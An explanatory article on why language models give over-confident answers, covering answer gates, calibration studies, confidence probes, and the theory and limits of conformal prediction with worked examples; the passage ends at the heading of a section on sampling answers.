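# Conformal prediction and ensembles as remedies for over-confident answers from language models

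## What is an answer gate, and why does nonsense get past it?

Conformal prediction and ensembles are two statistical methods for judging how far to trust a prediction. Both are older than the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. Researchers apply the methods to language models because these models answer almost any question fluently, including questions that have no answer, and are often over-confident. A model is over-confident when its confidence in an answer is higher than the answer's actual chance of being right.

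An answer gate is a rule that guards against over-confident answers from a language model. It releases the model's answer to a question x if a score s(x) is at least a threshold t, and otherwise abstains, usually by saying "I don't know". Nearly all the difficulty is in finding a good score, because changing t doesn't change how s ranks questions. If a question about an imaginary treaty scores as high as "What is the capital of France?", no value of t will make the gate abstain on the first and answer the second.

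Two figures describe how a gate performs. The answer rate is the share of questions that the gate lets the model answer. (Many papers call this "coverage", which means something else in conformal prediction.) The error among answers, also called selective risk, is the share of released answers that are wrong. If a gate releases 700 answers to 1,000 questions and 35 of them are wrong, the answer rate is 70% and the error among answers is 5%. Raising the threshold t lowers the answer rate and, if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, also lowers the error. If 100 nonsense questions are then added and all score above the original threshold, the gate releases 800 answers. Any direct answer to a nonsense question is wrong, so 135 of the 800 are wrong and the error among answers rises to about 17%.

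### Where the score comes from

The cheapest score is a probability that the model computes anyway. A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token y that might follow the text x, the network computes a number called a logit, L(y; x), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

P(y | x) = exp L(y; x) / Σ_z exp L(z; x)

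When the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, the probability of that letter can serve as s(x). For a longer answer, one can multiply the probabilities of its tokens.

Some companies do not give outsiders these probabilities. The simplest substitute is stated confidence, where the prompt asks the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This works with any model, but the number is generated text and need not match any probability inside the network.

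A developer can also train a classifier to predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly. The developer gives the model questions with known answers, records which ones it gets right, and trains the classifier on those records. The classifier's input may be the question alone or the network's activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Researchers call a small classifier on activations a probe.

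### Calibrated confidence and useful ranking

Confidence is calibrated when it matches the frequency of correct answers, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibrated confidence would make the gate's threshold easy to choose. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) point out in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* that a gate answering only when confidence is above 1 − ε would then be wrong at most a fraction ε of the time.

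Chat models do not meet that condition. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 of them on five sets of multiple-choice questions, and most gave their chosen letter a probability above 0.95 even when only about 60% of the answers were right. The more accurate models were no better calibrated.

A badly calibrated score can still separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one is miscalibrated, yet a threshold of 0.85 tells them apart perfectly. The usual measure of this ability is the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The better models' token probabilities did better than guessing by this measure, and 20 questions with known answers were enough to find a useful threshold. With that threshold, the models earned more points under a rule that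 penalised wrong answers and gave zero for abstaining.

Some of the over-confidence seems to arise when a developer turns a raw model into an assistant. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested raw models of up to 52 billion parameters and found the large ones well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Models with further training on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing all their logits by 2.5 before the softmax largely fixed this on three tests. Another of the paper's results is more worrying for nonsense questions. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too seldom.

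Evidence on the stated confidence of recent models is mixed. In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. Over-confidence returned on harder problems in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), which had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and then attempt them. The model's probabilities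 were far too high, but they were more often than not higher for the conjectures it settled than for those it didn't.

If only one of four options can be right, a model's stated confidences in them should add up to 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports average totals from about 135% to 243% when the user supplies the answer, and from about 198% to 315% when the answer is the model's own. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) suggests a reason. The researchers traced stated confidence to particular components inside the network, then swapped the model's wrong answer for the true one. They concluded that these components set the number according to whichever answer the model has committed to, and respond little to whether that answer is correct. If so, stated confidence is a poor guard against nonsense, because a model can commit to an answer to a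 nonsense question as firmly as to any other.

### The GPT-3 nonsense questions

The argument over whether language models can recognise nonsense goes back to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. That year Kevin Lacker published conversations in which GPT-3 gave straight answers to absurd questions, including a reply that a blade of grass has one eye. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded that the problem was the prompt, which had no instruction allowing GPT-3 to refuse. He added an introduction describing an AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, with two examples, and GPT-3 then rejected some of the absurd questions.

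Arram Sabeti tested the trick more widely in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. With a longer list of examples in the prompt, GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven sensible questions it wrongly flagged were about things nobody could expect it to know, such as Larry Page's email password.

Other mistakes showed how much GPT-3 relied on surface resemblance to the examples in its prompt. It labeled "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense because the prompt's only two questions beginning with "How" were nonsense. The error disappeared after Sabeti added two sensible "How" questions. GPT-3 also rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" after being given a nonsense example that mentioned rainbows and Hawaii.

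Two years later the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the same complaint to a larger public. Hofstadter, in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay for The Economist, printed questions that he and David Bender had put to GPT-3. Asked when Egypt was transported for the second time across the Golden Gate Bridge, it gave a date in October 2017. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that the system had no idea that it had no idea. A user of the forum LessWrong who goes by "rictic" replied with a prompt of Cammarata's kind, under which GPT-3 could often tell sensible questions from nonsensical ones. (Later chat models coped with Hofstadter's own examples without such help.)

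However, telling a model in the prompt to expect nonsense makes nonsense easier to detect. Suppose a feature of a question, such as an odd pairing of words, is 20 times as common in nonsense as in sensible questions. If a third of the questions are nonsense, a question with the feature has a 0.91 probability of being nonsense. If only one question in 10,000 is nonsense, that probability is 0.002. So GPT-3's success under rictic's prompt does not show that it would notice a lone nonsense question in ordinary use, which is what an answer gate has to do.

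Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and that it would reject meaningful questions if they were unusual. Davis (2022) therefore changed the prompt to allow three replies: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question that GPT-3 could not answer, and "yo be real" for nonsense. He gave one example of each, then asked 25 questions and published them all.

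GPT-3 answered seven of the 25 questions, five of them correctly. It replied "I don't know" to 14, including whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the Iliad. It replied "yo be real" to four. One was about the prophet Amos's pet lobster, but the other three were meaningful questions, such as whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. When Davis ran some of the questions under rictic's original wording, which does not mention "I don't know", GPT-3 gave wrong answers where it had previously abstained. Davis judged that the model did better than chance but was "certainly not reliable", and noted that the sample was very small. The test also covered only one model, which is now old, so the results are weak evidence. The distinction he drew is more useful now than his numbers, because a score for strangeness and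 a score for having no answer will differ on many questions.

### Kinds of nonsense

A nonsense input is one with no right answer, and some nonsense inputs are stranger than others. Random text is the easiest to detect because a string of letters and digits resembles nothing in ordinary writing. GPT-3 flagged both of Sabeti's examples with high confidence. A question about an invented thing may contain an invented word, as in "How do you sporgle a morgle?", or it may be harder to spot because it asks about a plausible syndrome named after a plausible doctor. In a category mistake, every word is familiar but the combination makes no sense, as in "How much does red weigh?" Some of these cases are borderline. Sabeti counted "How many kidneys does a pencil have?" as nonsense but conceded that "0" is a fair answer. The least strange kind is the fluent false premise, a well-formed question that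 assumes something untrue and can look exactly like a question with an answer.

Unusualness is therefore a useful signal at only one end of this range. The general term for a question the gate should catch is an unanswerable question, meaning one to which no direct answer is right, whether or not it looks odd.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked four families of open models about common facts, true facts that sound false (wombat droppings are cube-shaped), plausible inventions such as a conference talk that never took place, obvious inventions, and private or future matters that no model could know. Stated confidence was moderate on the common facts, lower on the unknowable matters, and highest on the plausible inventions. It predicted correct answers with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A gate based on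 stated confidence would therefore release the fabrications first. Inverting the score would raise the AUROC to between 0.64 and 0.72 on this collection, but the gate would then withhold answers to easy questions, such as the capital of France, and release answers that the model was unsure of.

Mason and Anand also argue that a system cannot handle some questions reliably if its reply depends on the question alone. Suppose a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest system would report the conclusion if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't. A system that sees only the question behaves identically in both cases, so it cannot give the right reply with a probability above one half in both. The proof is sound, but it holds the system fixed while the world changes. A real model's training data come from the actual world, and a study that exists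 usually leaves some trace in them. The argument does establish that inspecting the wording cannot settle such cases, so a gate needs some sign of what the model has learned.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited the small language model that Apple installs on its devices and opens to app developers. The model received 110 questions with a false premise and answered 69% of them with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. A gate with its threshold at 80 would have released all of those answers. Raising the threshold would hardly have helped, because on ordinary factual questions the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 and ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

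Three other small models, from Google, Meta and Mistral, gave confident answers to 26%, 13% and 7% of the same false-premise questions. Their stated confidence was no more informative on the factual questions, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. Their lower rates are probably due more to training to decline such questions or correct the premise than to a better confidence score.

Newer models seem to have less trouble with questions whose answers they plainly cannot know. One of the four categories in *ConfidenceBench* asks for facts that only someone on the spot could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The strong models mostly stated 25% confidence, the value for a blind guess among four options, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues found them slightly under-confident in this category. Unlike questions built on a false premise, however, these questions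 have right answers, and their wording makes it clear that the model cannot know them.

### Why the confidence stays high

Most classifiers estimate p(y | x), the probability of each label y given the input x. These probabilities must sum to one over the labels available to the classifier. A network trained to tell cats from dogs therefore divides all the probability between "cat" and "dog", even when the input is a photograph of a bus. It could divide the probability evenly, but ordinary training doesn't make it do so for kinds of input missing from the training data.

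Bayes' rule shows what has gone missing:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

The term p(x) measures how common the input is, and the formula divides by it. Suppose cats and dogs are equally frequent, and that a certain picture has probability 0.001 among cats and 0.00001 among dogs. The classifier should answer "cat" with probability 0.99. Now take a bizarre picture with probability 10⁻¹² among cats and 10⁻¹⁴ among dogs. The ratio is the same, so the answer is again "cat" with probability 0.99, although the picture is a billion times rarer. A confidence of this kind compares the known labels with one another and carries no information about how well any of them fits. (Classifiers that model p(x | y) keep that information.)

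Logistic regression, a simple and widely used classifier, shows how confidence can even grow with distance from the training data. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results to get a score z, and converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). An input with a score of 2 gets a probability of 0.88. If the classifier has no constant term, an input five times as far from the origin in the same direction gets a score of 10 and a probability of 0.99995. This happens even if the training data contains nothing that far out, because the classifier fits a straight line to the log-odds and extends it beyond the data.

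Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of neural networks behaves the same way. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region its outputs are linear functions of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the point αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are only finitely many. Each output then changes linearly with α at its own rate. The gap between the fastest-growing output and the others widens without limit, so the softmax probability for that output tends to 1. This holds for almost every x, provided that no two labels have exactly the same linear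 part in any region, a condition Hein and colleagues expect practically every trained network to satisfy.

Dividing the outputs by a fixed constant worked for Anthropic's assistants, but here it only delays the rise in confidence towards 1. A gate that abstains below a confidence threshold doesn't help either, because confidence on these inputs exceeds any threshold below 1. Hein and colleagues also showed that not all networks behave this way. A network of radial basis functions, which adds up bumps centred on the training examples, spreads its confidence almost evenly over the labels when the input is far from all the bumps.

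The theorem does not directly apply to language models. It requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply even to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. A prompt is a string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a language model's attention layers are not piecewise linear, as the theorem requires. The logistic example is closer, because many probes are logistic classifiers on activations and apply the same linear function to whatever activations a strange question produces. The mathematics predicts extreme confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but not in which direction. A probe that predicts whether the model knows the answer may therefore give a far-off input a probability near 0 or near 1. A probability near 0 can lead to a false "I don't know", which does less harm than a false answer.

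### A classifier for "I know"

Experiments on such classifiers support this. Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. For each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, they drew 30 answers from the model and used the share that were correct as the training target. They then tested the 52-billion-parameter model's classifier on arithmetic, supplying the last word of a story passage (LAMBADA), writing short Python functions, and school math word problems (GSM8K). For comparison, they trained a second version on all of these tasks except GSM8K.

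| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on all but GSM8K | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on all but GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

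The classifier sorted trivia questions well, and its probabilities were very well calibrated. It sorted arithmetic problems even better, but its probabilities there were miscalibrated, so a threshold chosen on trivia would have been wrong for arithmetic. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would have scored.

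Kadavath and colleagues note that the classifiers were mostly under-confident on new tasks. A gate built on this score would have withheld many good answers, which is the opposite of the failure people usually fear. On GSM8K, the classifier trained only on trivia was still mostly under-confident, but the one trained on four tasks was over-confident, even though it was better at separating problems the model could solve from those it couldn't. A gate using the second classifier could therefore let wrong answers through.

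All of these test questions had right answers, so the experiment concerns out-of-distribution inputs (inputs from a different source than the training data) and doesn't directly test nonsense. One side result is more relevant. P(IK) for a question about an obscure rodeo hall of fame rose from 18% to 78%, as it should, when the researchers supplied the relevant Wikipedia article. Hints for a mathematics problem also raised the score, but hints that led to a wrong answer partly fooled the classifier too. A false premise is also plausible but misleading context, so it may well have the same effect.

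Later studies have mostly confirmed the partial transfer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler probe in *No Answer Needed*. They averaged the activations for trivia questions the model would get right, and separately for those it would get wrong, then scored each new question by its position along the line between the two averages. On Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of their six models, the AUROC was 0.83 on trivia, 0.88 on a new set of questions about which country a city belongs to, and 0.50, or chance, on GSM8K. Some of the models replied "I don't know" unprompted, and the questions where they did so lay towards the low end of the line, so the direction seems to track something like confidence.

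The results get worse with more probes and larger shifts. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes on data that was progressively less like the test questions. They scored performance on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering of answers by quality and 0 is chance. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the best probes fell from 0.63 with matching training data to 0.46 when the training set left out the test dataset, and to 0.32 when it consisted of a single dataset from a different task. The plain probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no training and so isn't affected by these shifts, scored 0.57 throughout. When the training data didn't match the test questions, only one method beat token probability, in the mildest setting and on one of the two models, and that method used token probability as an input. On long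 answers, however, token probability did no better than chance.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of probe input under matched conditions and found the same drop, which was steepest between different tasks. Compact summaries of the network's probabilities and activations held up better than raw activations, which work best on familiar data. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports slightly more encouraging results for small shifts. Its probes carried over reasonably well to new datasets in the same subject, but inconsistently to new subjects.

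One might instead train the probe on unanswerable questions. The danger, which Davis saw in GPT-3, is that it learns to recognize their wording rather than whether they can be answered. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) compared such probes, across subjects, with a baseline that looks only at which words occur in the question. The probes beat the baseline by a wide margin on mathematical questions and on questions to be answered from a given passage. But on collections of questions about things that nobody knows, the wording alone was enough to separate answerable from unanswerable. A high AUROC on such a collection may therefore reflect how the question writers chose their words, in which case a false premise in ordinary words would get past the gate.

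Conformal prediction and ensembles are two common proposals for a better gate. Conformal prediction takes any available score and uses held-out questions with known answers to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. An ensemble gives the same input to several models and uses their disagreement as the score, in the hope that they disagree more on inputs they have not learned to answer.

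## How does conformal prediction turn a confidence score into a guarantee?

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a prediction set, which contains every candidate answer that the method does not rule out. The user chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, for example 90% of the time. This probability is called the coverage. The guarantee holds however over-confident the model is, because it needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. With a bad model, however, the sets can be too large to be useful.

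Conformal prediction grew out of the theory of random sequences, which Vladimir Vovk studied in Moscow under Andrey Kolmogorov. In a long row of zeros with a single 1, the 1 is atypical because a very short computer program can pick it out. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, trace the nonconformity score to this notion of atypicality.

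Alexander Gammerman, Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published a first version of the method in 1998. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer wrote the standard account, the 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. The original version refits the model for every candidate answer to every new question, which would take far too much computation with a large language model. Split conformal prediction, which dates from 2002 and is now the most widely used version, leaves the model as it is and only sets a threshold.

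### Setting the threshold

The developer needs a calibration set, meaning n questions with known answers that played no part in training the model. The developer also picks an error rate α, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage. There are four steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score r(x, y), a number that is high when answer y fits question x badly. If the model gives every option a probability p(y | x), the score can simply be 1 − p(y | x).
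2. Compute the score of the right answer to each calibration question, which gives n numbers.
3. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest and take the k-th as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new question, compute the score of every candidate answer and keep all those that score q or less.

With 19 calibration questions of four options each and α = 0.1, k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.82, the model gave the right answer to that calibration question a probability of 0.18. For each new question, the method then keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.18.

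The size of the prediction set reflects how uncertain the model is about a new question. If the model gives the four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the set contains the first two. If it gives each option 0.25, the set contains all four. If it gives one option 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the set contains only that option.

If k is larger than n, the calibration set is too small for the chosen α, so the threshold is infinite and the method keeps every candidate. At α = 0.1, this happens with fewer than nine calibration questions.

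### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Questions drawn independently from a single source are exchangeable, and so are questions drawn at random without replacement from a fixed pool, although these are not independent. The assumption fails if the new question comes from a different source or if the model saw the calibration questions during training.

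In the example, the 19 calibration scores can be ranked together with the score of the right answer to the new question. This new score isn't known in advance, because the right answer isn't. But if the questions are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The prediction set contains the right answer exactly when the new score is no higher than the threshold, which happens when it ranks among the lowest 18. The probability of that is 18/20, or 90%.

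With n calibration questions the same argument gives a coverage of k/(n + 1). Because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, and rounding adds less than 1,

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 19 questions, coverage must be between 90% and 95%, and with 999 it must be between 90% and 90.1%. Ties between scores can only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds but the upper bound may not. For example, if every answer gets the same score, the method keeps them all and coverage is 100%.

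The n + 1 in the formula also follows from the proof. With ten calibration questions and a 90% target, the formula gives k = 10. Using the 9th smallest score instead would cover 90% of the calibration answers, but coverage for a new question would be only 9/11, or about 82%, because the new score has 11 possible places in the ranking and only nine of them are low enough.

This argument holds whatever the score measures and however good or bad the model is. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, give a short proof that any method that guarantees this coverage for all exchangeable data must be a form of conformal prediction, a converse that specialists already knew. A developer who wants the guarantee can choose a better score, but the method will still rely on the ranking argument.

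### Why the score still matters

The coverage guarantee holds even when the score is useless, in which case the user learns nothing from the set. Suppose the score is a random number unrelated to the question or the answer. The ranking argument still applies, so the right answer stays in the set 90% of the time. But each wrong answer also stays in 90% of the time, so a question with four options gets a set of 3.6 options on average.

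Over-confidence can also make the prediction sets larger. A chat model as over-confident as many of those that Plaut and colleagues tested may give the right option a probability below 0.05 on about 40% of the calibration questions. More than a tenth of the scores are then above 0.95, so the threshold is too, and the method has to keep some options to which the model gives less than a 5% chance. These larger sets correct for the over-confidence only on average. If the model gives one option a probability of 0.9999 on a new question, the set may still contain only that option.

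Even when the probabilities are exactly right, the plain score 1 − p(y | x) can produce sets that contain the right answer less often for hard questions than for easy ones. For example, suppose half the questions are easy, with all the probability on one option, and half are hard, with probabilities of 0.47, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.08. With a large calibration set and α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.65, so the method keeps options with a probability of at least 0.35. The sets then contain the right answer for 100% of the easy questions but only 82% of the hard ones. The average is 91%, which meets the 90% guarantee even though coverage on the hard questions is below 90%.

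Romano, Sesia and Candès proposed a score to even this out in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020), and their method is called adaptive prediction sets. An option's score is its own probability plus the probabilities of all the options ranked above it. On the hard questions above, the four options score 0.47, 0.82, 0.92 and 1. The full method then subtracts a random fraction of the option's own probability from its score. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the correct answer's score is then spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every question, easy or hard, so a threshold of about 0.9 works for them all.

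In the example, the adaptive method keeps the top two options of a hard question every time and the third option 80% of the time. Coverage on hard questions rises from 82% to 90%, and their average set grows from 2 options to 2.8. (On the easy questions, the random fraction leaves the set empty one time in ten, so practical versions keep the top option anyway.)

Romano and colleagues tested this on simulated data with ten classes. To measure unevenness, they searched for the slice of at least a tenth of the data where coverage was worst. All the methods reached 90% coverage overall. In the worst slice, the plain score fell well short of 90% even when it used the true probabilities, while the adaptive score stayed close to 90%. On images of handwritten digits, the adaptive score also did well with a neural network. With a random forest classifier, which seems to have estimated the probabilities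 poorly, every method fell short in the worst slice.

The adaptive score helps when the model's probabilities reflect which questions are hard, but it can't help much when the model gives a confident answer to a nonsensical question. If a false premise leads the model to put 0.97 on one option, both scores will usually produce a set containing only that option.

### An average over questions

The guarantee applies to average coverage over all questions, so coverage can be much lower for some groups of questions. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the prediction sets are always right about group A and never right about group B, overall coverage is 90%, which meets a 90% target. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a medical example in which a doctor's predictions have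 95% coverage over all patients but might have 0% coverage for those under 25.

Statisticians call the average kind marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is the stronger property that most people probably have in mind when they hear "90%":

P(the set contains the right answer | the question is x) ≥ 1 − α, for every x

An answer gate needs something close to conditional coverage because it decides on each question individually. For nonsense inputs, coverage is zero at any threshold, since a set of direct answers to an unanswerable question can't contain a right one. If such questions are rare, they barely lower overall coverage.

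No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without further assumptions. Vovk (2012) proved this for both classification and numerical predictions in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. Tibshirani and colleagues' version of the argument goes roughly as follows.

A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every single question, wherever the questions come from, must give large answer sets for rare questions, even ones that are easy for the model. Suppose a question x₀ is so rare that it never appears in the calibration set. Imagine a second world that is the same as ours except that the right answer to x₀ is chosen at random from its four options. The calibration data look the same in both worlds, so the method treats x₀ the same way in both. In the second world, its set must contain a randomly chosen option at least 90% of the time, so it must hold at least 3.6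 of the four options on average. The set must therefore be just as large in our world.

This is no better than the random score above, which also kept 3.6 options. Strictly, the theorem applies to inputs whose exact value has zero probability, such as points on a continuous scale, and a question made of words has some tiny probability of recurring. This makes little practical difference, because a question with a one-in-a-million chance of being asked has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing among 1,000 calibration questions. Vovk notes that the difficulty disappears for an input that recurs often enough, because the method can then calibrate on copies of that input alone.

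A natural compromise is to require coverage only within groups of a reasonable size, say every group that makes up at least 10% of the questions. A crude way to get 90% coverage in every such group is to aim for 99% overall and accept much larger sets. If the sets miss the right answer on at most 1% of all questions, they can miss it on at most 10% of the questions in any such group. Barber and colleagues, working with intervals for numerical predictions, proved that no method can do essentially better if it has to work for every possible group and every distribution.

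The developer can do better by defining the groups in advance. Vovk describes a version in which each category of question has its own calibration questions and threshold, and the 1 − α guarantee then holds within each category. A gate could have one threshold for history and another for chemistry, provided there are enough calibration questions for both. But the system has to identify each new question's category. A separate category for false premises would require a way to recognise them, which is the problem the gate was supposed to solve.

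Researchers are still looking for useful guarantees between marginal and conditional ones, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews many recent attempts. Each of these attempts has to restrict the groups, assume something about the data, or settle for a weaker target.

### The luck of the calibration set

The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. In practice a developer usually draws one set and keeps the resulting threshold, so the actual coverage from then on is a fixed number that may be above or below 90%.

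Vovk worked out how much coverage varies between calibration sets. If there are no ties, coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For the example with 19 questions, this is Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 0.9, but about 42% of calibration sets would give coverage below 90% and about 8% would give coverage below 80%. With 1,000 calibration questions, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that this many questions is enough for most purposes.

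A more cautious developer can build in a margin. One of Vovk's results is that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true error rate is at most

α + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 0.039. To be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage, the developer would run the method with α = 0.061 instead of 0.1. This formula is simple but rather pessimistic. Vovk also gives an exact calculation, which allows an α of about 0.085.

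The margin protects against an unlucky sample of questions from the right source. Neither the margin nor a larger calibration set helps group B, because both only bring the average closer to its target.

### Set size in language models

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, used the size of prediction sets to compare the uncertainty of language models. Their main comparison covered open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are now several generations old, so the scores are outdated, though the patterns are still instructive.

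They prepared 10,000 multiple-choice questions for each of five tasks: general knowledge, reading comprehension, commonsense inference, choosing a reply in a dialogue and choosing a summary of a document. They used half the questions for calibration and half for testing, with α = 0.1. Each question had six options, always including "I don't know" and "None of the above". The table gives averages over the five tasks for four of the models.

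| Model | Accuracy | Coverage, plain score | Set size, plain score | Coverage, adaptive score | Set size, adaptive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 74.0% | 90.7% | 1.64 | 95.2% | 2.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 90.2% | 2.14 | 93.4% | 2.71 |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.4% | 90.3% | 2.31 | 92.9% | 2.82 |
| Falcon-7B | 24.8% | 90.2% | 3.75 | 90.2% | 3.74 |

Coverage with the plain score was almost exactly 90% for all four models, including Falcon-7B, which did no better than guessing among the four ordinary options. Its sets contained 3.75 options on average, close to the 3.6 that a random score would give with only those four options. The guarantee therefore holds in practice even for a model that is guessing, and the large sets show how poorly the model performs.

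The adaptive score produced larger sets for the better models and exceeded the 90% coverage target, probably because Ye and colleagues left out the random fraction. Theory suggests that the plain score would have an advantage anyway. Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2026 that the score 1/p(y | x), where p is the true probability of the answer, gives the smallest sets on average. In split conformal prediction, 1 − p(y | x) gives the same sets, because both scores rank the answers in the same order. But a language model supplies only an estimate of p, and sets that are smallest on average can still miss the correct answer too often on hard questions.

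More accurate models did not always have smaller sets. In the dialogue task, InternLM-7B was right 44% of the time and MPT-7B only 24%, yet their sets were about the same size, at 3.63 and 3.59 options. Chat versions of Llama 2 also had larger sets than the raw models, even when the chat versions were more accurate. This fits Kadavath and colleagues' finding that training a model to be an assistant can worsen its calibration.

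Sets with a single option matter most for an answer gate, because the gate could release the one remaining answer. Ye and colleagues measured InternLM-7B's accuracy on the general-knowledge questions by set size. With the plain score, the model was right 80% of the time when the set had one option and 13% of the time when it had all six. Set size therefore helped predict accuracy, but a fifth of the single answers were wrong, twice the error rate that someone might expect from a method with 90% coverage. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which averages over sets of all sizes. With the adaptive score, 93% of the single answers were right.

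Accurate models raise a different problem. On reading comprehension, Qwen-14B was right 91.5% of the time, and its sets with the plain score had an average size of 1.00. When the top answer is right more than 90% of the time, the method can reach its coverage target by returning only that answer for almost every question. The sets then no longer flag the 8.5% of answers that are wrong. A developer with a stronger model has to choose a smaller α to get sets with more than one answer, and then needs more calibration questions.

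The benchmark provides little evidence about how models handle unanswerable questions. Every question included "I don't know" and "None of the above" as options, but neither was ever correct, so a model would not have lowered its score by never choosing them.

Ye and colleagues also tested the method on questions without options, where it first has to find candidate answers. They took 10,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, had each model generate 20 answers to each question, and scored each answer by how improbable its wording was under the model. Coverage fell short of 90% for all seven models, ranging from 88.9% for Qwen-72B to 76.5% for Falcon-7B. Sometimes none of the 20 answers was right, so no threshold could put the right answer in the set. If a question has no right answer, this happens however many answers the model generates.

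## How is the guarantee used to choose between answering and abstaining?

A system that chooses between answering and abstaining must give one answer or none, but split conformal prediction returns a set of answers chosen from a list of candidates. Free text has no such list, because a model could write far more sentences than any program can score. Some researchers therefore sample answers until the set probably contains a good one. Others delete doubtful claims from a single answer, or calibrate a confidence threshold below which the model abstains.

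### Sampling until the set contains a good answer

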